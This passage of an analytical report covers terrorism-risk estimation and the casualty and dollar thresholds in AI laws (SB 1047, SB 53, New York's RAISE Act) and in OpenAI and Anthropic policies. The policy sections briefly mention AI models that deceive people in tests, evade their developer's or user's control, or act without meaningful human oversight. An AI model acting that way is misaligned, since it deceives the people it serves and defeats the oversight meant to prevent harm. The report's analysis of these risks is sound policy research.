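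Secrecy would solve that problem, but Brown and Cox give another example in which the attacker never sees the analysis. The attacker can afford one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan, which would reduce its death toll by 900,000, or divide the budget, which would reduce the toll of either plan by 800,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending against that. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether a plan will work:

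| What the attacker can find out | Expected lives saved by defending against B | Expected lives saved by dividing the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox calculate the middle row, and the others follow from their numbers. A defender who doesn't know which row applies has good reason to divide the budget, because dividing it loses 60,000 lives at worst and saves 198,000 at best.

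The further claim that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can investigate both plans is less convincing. Investigating both lowers the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 percent, because the attacker gives up when neither plan will work. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 percent.

Ezell replied that intelligence analysts take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they lack. They had illustrated this with an invented record of attacks in which type A succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B 11 percent. Type A looked more dangerous only because elite attackers mostly chose it. Elite attackers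 succeeded in 50 percent of type A attacks and 91 percent of type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5 percent of type A and 10 percent of type B. A defence that pushed attackers from A to B would roughly double each group's success rate.

Brown and Cox also replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true of a claim that the method always works, but a "first-order indicator" can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Neither side could show how often the indicator is wrong, because there have been too few attacks to check it against.

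Analysts can assign a probability to an attack, as Ezell argues, but that probability may change once the defender acts on it, as Brown and Cox argue. That change matters most when someone uses the estimate to calculate the benefit of a safeguard. Righetti's model covers one kind of attacker and one kind of weapon. If a safeguard led some of those attackers to use a different weapon, the model's estimate of deaths prevented would be too high.

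### The Lugar survey

Brown and Cox cite psychologist Philip Tetlock's research as showing that experts' forecasts of political and military events are slightly worse than random guesses. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and others as a sign that such forecasts can be useful. The best-known test of forecasts about attacks with unconventional weapons is a survey by Richard Lugar, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

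Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, sent questions to 132 specialists and received 85 replies. They gave these probabilities for the following ten years:

| Event | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack affecting much of a city | 40% | 40% |

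None of these attacks happened in that decade. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none had happened since. They had to use some judgement, because the questions did not define "major" or "numerous fatalities".

The forecasts look too high, but the absence of an attack is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Lugar put the combined risk over ten years at up to 70 percent, which leaves at least a 30 percent chance of no attack. If a sceptic had put the risk at 10 percent, a decade without an attack would have been three times as likely on the sceptic's figure as on Lugar's. That is a reason to move only somewhat towards the sceptic's estimate. Anyone who was certain of an attack was wrong, including at least one respondent who put the chance of a nuclear attack within five years at 100 percent.

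The survey also had weaknesses that were apparent in 2005. Lugar, who had co-written the law that funded the securing of Soviet weapons and wanted more attention for such work, chose the respondents with his staff. Almost four-fifths of them thought their country spent too little on preventing the spread of these weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues found an unusually large number of answers between 50 and 59 percent. Some of those respondents may have meant only that they didn't know.

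Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most documents citing it ignored the warning. Their report (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2024) also quotes an analysis that gives 29.2 percent as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey question asked about an attack anywhere in the world. Righetti reports the survey's combined five-year estimate as 50 percent, but Lugar wrote "as high as 50%" and had not asked respondents for a combined figure.

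### The Rees and Pinker wager

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that a single event of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Under the terms Ostertag quotes, casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths.

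The Covid-19 pandemic easily caused that many casualties, so the bet depends on how it began. A laboratory accident would favour Rees, and a natural origin would favour Pinker. UnHerd reported after the deadline that the bet was still unsettled. Rees returned to the subject in June 2021 in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, under a headline about whether it was time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, wrote in the Spectator that he expected Rees to have to pay but thought that would be the wrong result.

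Rees and Pinker carefully defined how many casualties would count, but they could not ensure that anyone could establish the cause. The same difficulty could affect Righetti's estimates, which concern epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers. Even if either Rees or Pinker clearly won their bet, we would learn little about the right probability in 2017, because a single outcome is compatible with a forecast of 5 percent or 40 percent.

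### What a quiet period proves

Twenty years without an attack are good evidence against a high annual probability. If the probability were 14 percent a year, the chance of going 20 years without an attack would be only about 5 percent. But the same record is very weak evidence about the much lower probabilities in current biological models. The chance of 20 years without an attack is 97 percent on Righetti's baseline of 0.15 percent a year, and 81 percent on his figure for AI assistance, 1.05 percent a year. It would take more than 300 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

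Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. AI matched specialists on a virology test years before most forecasters expected, and models have continued to exceed expectations in 2026. This is a good reason to expect capable models sooner, but it doesn't justify raising every estimate of attacks. Test scores, which are available within weeks of a model's release, measure what the model can do, but an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can do the practical work. In the laboratory trial with novices, forecasters overestimated success at the practical work, both with and without AI. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the number of successful attackers.

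### Ranges, sensitivity analysis and ratings

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by publishing the median, the mean and the range together. The range may still be too narrow, since it reflects only the doubts of the people who supplied the numbers. Human and simulated experts, for example, could differ more than tenfold on the same ransomware scenario. But even a wide range is sometimes enough to make a decision. If expected harm ranges from 9 to 1,170 units, that strongly supports a precaution that is worthwhile above 5 units, but doesn't settle whether to take one that is worthwhile only above 50.

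Brown and Cox recommend considering all the probabilities that fit the evidence and choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. This protects against a confident wrong guess, but someone has to decide which probabilities fit the evidence, and one far-fetched possibility can determine the choice.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter most. Suppose an estimate is the product of five independent inputs, four known to within a factor of 3 and the fifth only to within a factor of 10. The estimate is then uncertain by a factor of about 24 in either direction. Learning one of the first four inputs exactly would reduce that to 20, while learning the fifth exactly would reduce it to 9. In attack models, the least certain input is often how many people will try, which is also among the hardest to study.

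Other researchers avoid point estimates altogether. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, published in August, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a war between great powers increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as AI advances. They divide expected harm into attempt rate, success rate and severity. They then rate how likely each is to rise, using the British intelligence agencies' standard phrases for probability:

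| Route to greater harm | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills spreading from conflict zones | Unlikely | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-assisted planning | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Lowest |

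They conclude that more conflict is "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm. ORAU, a consortium of American universities, points out that "likely" means different things to different people, and to the same person in different situations. The British phrases reduce this problem because they correspond to numerical ranges.

Readers can easily see from the table where they disagree. They might, for instance, question the evidence for the first row, which includes a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly went to Ukraine for drone training, but Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the rise began before those reports.

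Correlation between the routes is a problem for ratings too. Kempkey and colleagues treat the routes separately and note that this could understate the total if the routes reinforce one another, or count the same cause more than once if all of them depend on the spread of AI. Ratings that give only a direction also cannot be combined when they conflict. If attempts rise by half and the success rate falls by half, expected harm falls by a quarter, but someone who knew only the direction of each change could not tell whether harm had risen or fallen.

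Kempkey and colleagues stress that "highly likely" describes their confidence that a factor will rise, and that the rise may be small. This limits their broader argument that the evidence poorly supports the view that these smaller conflicts matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk. They do not estimate the risk from great-power war, and a likely increase of unknown size is compatible with that view being either true or false.

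## How have casualty figures entered AI laws and company policies?

Since 2023, AI companies have used numbers of deaths and dollar amounts to define the harms they most want to prevent. American legislators have done the same since 2024. These harm thresholds set a minimum for the severity factor in the expected-harm formula. They don't account for the event's probability or the attacker's spending.

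| Rule and date of the text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What the threshold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, August 2024 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | Would have restricted release |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | Replaced before it took effect |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Defines the risks that companies must assess and report |
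| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as California |
| OpenAI's policy, April 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Guides safeguards and release |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | No number | No number | Guides safeguards and release |

### What happens above the threshold

SB 53, enacted as the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, one of the largest AI models, will materially contribute to harm above the threshold. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

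The threshold counts serious injuries and deaths equally. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed far fewer than 50 people, but about 700 needed hospital treatment, so a similar attack would probably exceed the threshold. People often shorten the threshold to "50 deaths", as the legislators' own briefing does in its summary (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

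SB 53 assigns duties to companies based on the computing power used to train their models and on their revenue, not on a number of casualties. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earns over $500 million a year must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. The law does not itself forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million.

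Developers must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, and the threshold for some of these is much lower. For example, a developer must report losing control of a frontier model if one person is hurt.

New York's amended law, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. It allows 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

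The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The definition of that term included "mass casualties" but did not specify a number, so a company might have had to guess whether a release was legal. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted, with no alternative threshold in dollars.

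### Where California's number came from

In June 2024, a committee amended SB 1047 to add "mass casualties" alongside the existing $500 million figure for cyberattacks and for crimes committed by AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) explains the other main amendments at length, including why the computing threshold might need updating, but gives no basis for the $500 million.

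Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". He then commissioned a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53.

The version of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion. By 5 September, the threshold had fallen to more than 50 people, while the dollar figure stayed the same. The committee's September analysis lists a dozen changes that legislators had made to address opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower casualty figure is not on the list, and the passage that introduces the definition does not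 explain it.

A lower threshold covers more events, so the change ran against the general direction of the amendments. Supporters may have won it by making concessions elsewhere, but the committee's analysis doesn't establish that.

Other edits to the same definition probably mattered more. In July the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and assisting in a cyberattack was enough. The final text requires a single incident and, for cyberattacks, a model acting without meaningful human oversight. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay estimate that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years. Even if the total exceeded 50, those deaths would not count as a catastrophe under the final text, because they were spread over many attacks and the criminals directed the attacks themselves.

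Evidence about AI influenced the bill, but it didn't include an estimate of expected deaths. In discussing risk, the committee cites a classroom exercise with chatbots, progress in automated hacking, and tests in which models deceived people. These examples suggest that serious harm is possible, but they give no basis for choosing between a threshold of 50 people and one of 100.

Righetti's model would not have helped with that choice either, because it counts only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. To base the choice on estimates, legislators would have needed to know how many incidents were likely to harm between 51 and 100 people, and how much planning for them would cost companies. That cost is probably small, because a company with a plan for an attack on 101 people already has most of a plan for an attack on 51. An arbitrary threshold therefore does little damage in a disclosure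 law, but it would do more in a law like SB 1047, where the threshold helped to decide whether a company could sell its product.

California has no scheduled review of the casualty figure in its definition of catastrophic risk. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

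### How the number spread

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) still contrasts that figure with California's 50. Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor agreed on a version that used much of California's wording but kept several of New York's provisions.

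Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now share a definition.

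Bargaining and precedent explain New York's casualty threshold well. The industry wanted weaker requirements, yet the final threshold is lower than the one legislators had passed. This makes sense if both sides cared more about matching California than about the number itself. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has since also enacted a frontier AI law.

In October 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal bill with the same threshold, defining catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). Anthropic had supported California's SB 53 and was probably following it. The threshold could become national law because California already uses it, even though California published no reason for choosing it.

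Members of Congress produced several other plans in 2026:

- In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Republican and a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about advanced AI.
- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
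- In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.
- On 19 November, three House members from both parties released an outline for a broad safety law, which they announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

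These plans would use harm thresholds differently. If the government can block a model, it needs a standard for how much harm is too much and how likely that harm must be, so releases would again depend partly on a number, as in SB 1047. A right to sue needs no threshold, because one injured person can bring a case. Overriding state laws could remove the existing thresholds without replacing them.

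### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what precautions a model needs. Under the April 2025 version, harm counted as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version, from December 2023, had a similar dollar figure but described the casualties only as "many individuals".

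OpenAI uses this definition to help choose which dangers to track, then bases its precautions on a model's abilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. Under the 2025 policy, such a model needed safeguards against severe harm before release. A model at the next level, "Critical", needed them during development too.

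Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe. OpenAI later used figures so similar that the thresholds look like an industry convention. Neither company published a calculation with its definition.

Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do not specify a number of casualties. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19. These thresholds guide decisions about safeguards and release, and a model that reaches CB-1 can still be released with safeguards.

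Test results have clearly affected companies' decisions about safeguards, as when Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4. There is much less public evidence that estimates of expected deaths have changed a company's policy or an AI law. Companies may have made such estimates privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether those would have led to different thresholds. Casualty figures have had a similarly modest visible effect on talks on an autonomous weapons treaty.

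### Why a capability threshold needs a model of harm

It is reasonable to base precautions on capabilities, because a company can test what a model does before any attack happens. But someone still has to decide how much capability is too much, and that depends on how much harm would follow.

Suppose an AI model doubles the success rate of attackers with science degrees and changes nothing else. Total expected deaths would rise by 5 percent if those attackers originally accounted for 5 percent of them, and by 80 percent if they accounted for 80 percent. The model's test score is the same in both cases, so a company that sets a limit based on the score alone is implicitly assuming what share of expected deaths those attackers account for.

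At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. Most of their policies relied on capability thresholds. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, also think these thresholds conceal a judgement about how much risk to accept.

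They recommend estimating both the likelihood and the severity of harm, and grading severity on a common scale, for example 0 to 10 deaths, then 11 to 100. They also recommend that thresholds include a margin of safety, because tests can miss a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a limit as low as halfway to the level of a human expert, because a company can't recall them.

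One option is to compare the limit with the top of a result's uncertainty range instead of its average, which can reverse the conclusion. Active Site's laboratory trial found no benefit from AI on average, but its uncertainty range extended to a 2.62-fold rise in the success rate. A company with a limit of twofold uplift would pass the model if it used the average, but investigate further if it used the top of the range.

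Raman and colleagues also warn against comparing each new model only with models already on the market, because small increases in risk can add up. They want regulators and other outsiders to help set the thresholds, and cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts thought third parties should do so.

The researchers' own threshold for weapons is still vague enough that two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. It applies when a model is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature, and they define "substantial" as greater than detectable. They accept that giving novices knowledge might be tolerable if their chance of carrying out an attack were close to zero, but they lack reliable estimates of that chance and so prefer to be cautious.

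This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, provided readers can see how much caution has been added. If three teams each double their part of an estimate to be safe, the result is eight times too high, and readers may add another margin. It would be better to estimate each part as accurately as possible and apply one stated margin at the end.

### Do the thresholds neglect smaller attacks?

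In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that AI companies focus on weapons of mass destruction and neglect more likely dangers. He points out that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Many of their attacks fail because of incompetence and poor logistics, and AI could help them overcome both.

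He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which five people died, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. If AI made more attacks as deadly as Oklahoma City, the combined toll would be severe. He also cites a bombing in Las Vegas in January 2025 and a school shooting in Canada in February 2026, in which the attackers used or allegedly consulted ChatGPT.

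The cases are good evidence that violent people use chatbots, but they don't show what the attackers would have achieved without a chatbot. The comparison of bombings shows how much an attacker's competence can matter, but not that a chatbot would provide it. Brobst's argument best supports measuring uplift in conventional attacks, which companies have studied much less than uplift in biology.

Lowering SB 53's casualty threshold would not meet Brobst's objection. The Oklahoma City bombing killed more than three times as many people as the threshold requires, but a similar attack planned with a chatbot's help would fall outside the law's definition because conventional bombs are not on its list of weapons. The law also excludes information available elsewhere in a similar form, whereas Brobst is worried about AI making public information easier to use. SB 1047 might have covered such a bombing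 because it included other harms of comparable severity.

A minimum casualty threshold can also exclude most of the expected harm. Suppose 20 attacks a year kill ten people each, and there is a 1 percent annual chance of an attack that kills 10,000. The small attacks cause 200 deaths a year, while the large one causes an expected 100. A policy with a threshold of 50 casualties would cover only the large one. Raman and colleagues recommend that thresholds account for smaller harms that accumulate.

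Defenders of the current focus can reply that the answer changes if the large attack is deadlier. If it would kill a million people, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Police also have long experience with bombs and guns, and society can learn from each small attack but may not get the chance to apply what it learns from a large one. Stricter limits on conventional topics would also affect many more innocent users, since people have ordinary reasons to translate manuals or ask about spare parts.

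These are good reasons for keeping the strongest precautions for the largest dangers, but not for ignoring the smaller ones. A company could at least publish what it finds about the smaller dangers. Brobst asks for similar attention to both, with more specialists in conventional weapons and closer cooperation with law enforcement.

GovAI's *AI and Bomb Plots* distinguishes between two effects that AI could have, which most tests overlook. It could make plotters more skilled, or it could make them harder to detect, for instance by replacing people they would otherwise have had to contact for help. Police foil a large fraction of bomb plots, so making plotters harder to detect could be important even if their skill increases only slightly. In a hypothetical country where police stop 80 percent of plots, a fall to 60 percent would double the number that go ahead, from 20 in 100 to 40, even if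 plotters were no more skilled.

A test of technical skill would not measure this. Righetti's biological model includes an attacker's chance of being stopped, but he assumed that AI would leave it roughly unchanged. GovAI's preliminary review of past cases finds precedents for both effects but does not measure AI's contribution to either.

### Lives and dollars

Dividing SB 53's $1 billion threshold by its 50-person threshold gives $20 million per person. In July 2025, when the bill's threshold was 100 people, the figure was $10 million. OpenAI's wording is too vague for an exact figure, but 2,000 people and $200 billion would give $100 million per person. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million.

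The $20 million can't be read as the value California places on a life. Legislators doubled the implied exchange rate between property and lives in two months without explaining why, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had meant to set one. The thresholds also count a serious injury the same as a death, although governments usually assign a lower value to preventing an injury. Critics can still fairly object that such rules equate property with lives.

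SB 53 sets separate thresholds for casualties and damage, and exceeding either one is enough. The law doesn't convert one kind of harm into the other. An incident that killed exactly 50 people and caused exactly $1 billion in damage would cross neither threshold, since each requires more. If the deaths were converted to dollars at $20 million per person and added to the damage, the total would be $2 billion, twice the damage threshold.

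A high dollar threshold makes a law less likely to cover purely financial attacks, and inflation lowers a fixed threshold in real terms. SB 1047 would have adjusted its $500 million threshold for inflation every year. New York's definition has no such adjustment, so its $1 billion threshold will gradually cover smaller losses, while its casualty threshold stays at 50 people.

Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's definition, because the estimate is an average that includes many years without an epidemic, while the definition applies to a single event. An epidemic as deadly as the average one in his model would exceed OpenAI's threshold for deaths, without any need to convert those deaths into dollars.

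### Who gains from the figures

A company that publishes alarming estimates may attract attention, suggest that its products are powerful, or encourage rules that its competitors will struggle to follow. Anthropic backed SB 53 and has proposed a federal bill, so readers have reason to check its claims about danger. But SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law burdens Anthropic more than it burdens a new rival. Legislators added a revenue test in July, initially set at $100 million, to spare smaller startups.

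Companies also have a motive to understate danger, since worrying results bring restrictions. A company's interests therefore don't show whether its figures are too high or too low. Outside checks would help in either case, so the removal of independent audits from SB 53 matters more than the change in its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

If a company announces that a model is safe enough to release but withholds its casualty estimate, outsiders can't tell whether it expected little harm or was willing to accept a lot. But publishing a full account of how it reached the estimate could help an attacker.

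Laws in California and New York let companies remove material from published documents to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Neither law requires an estimate of probability or expected deaths, so a company can comply without giving readers enough information to work out how much risk it has accepted.
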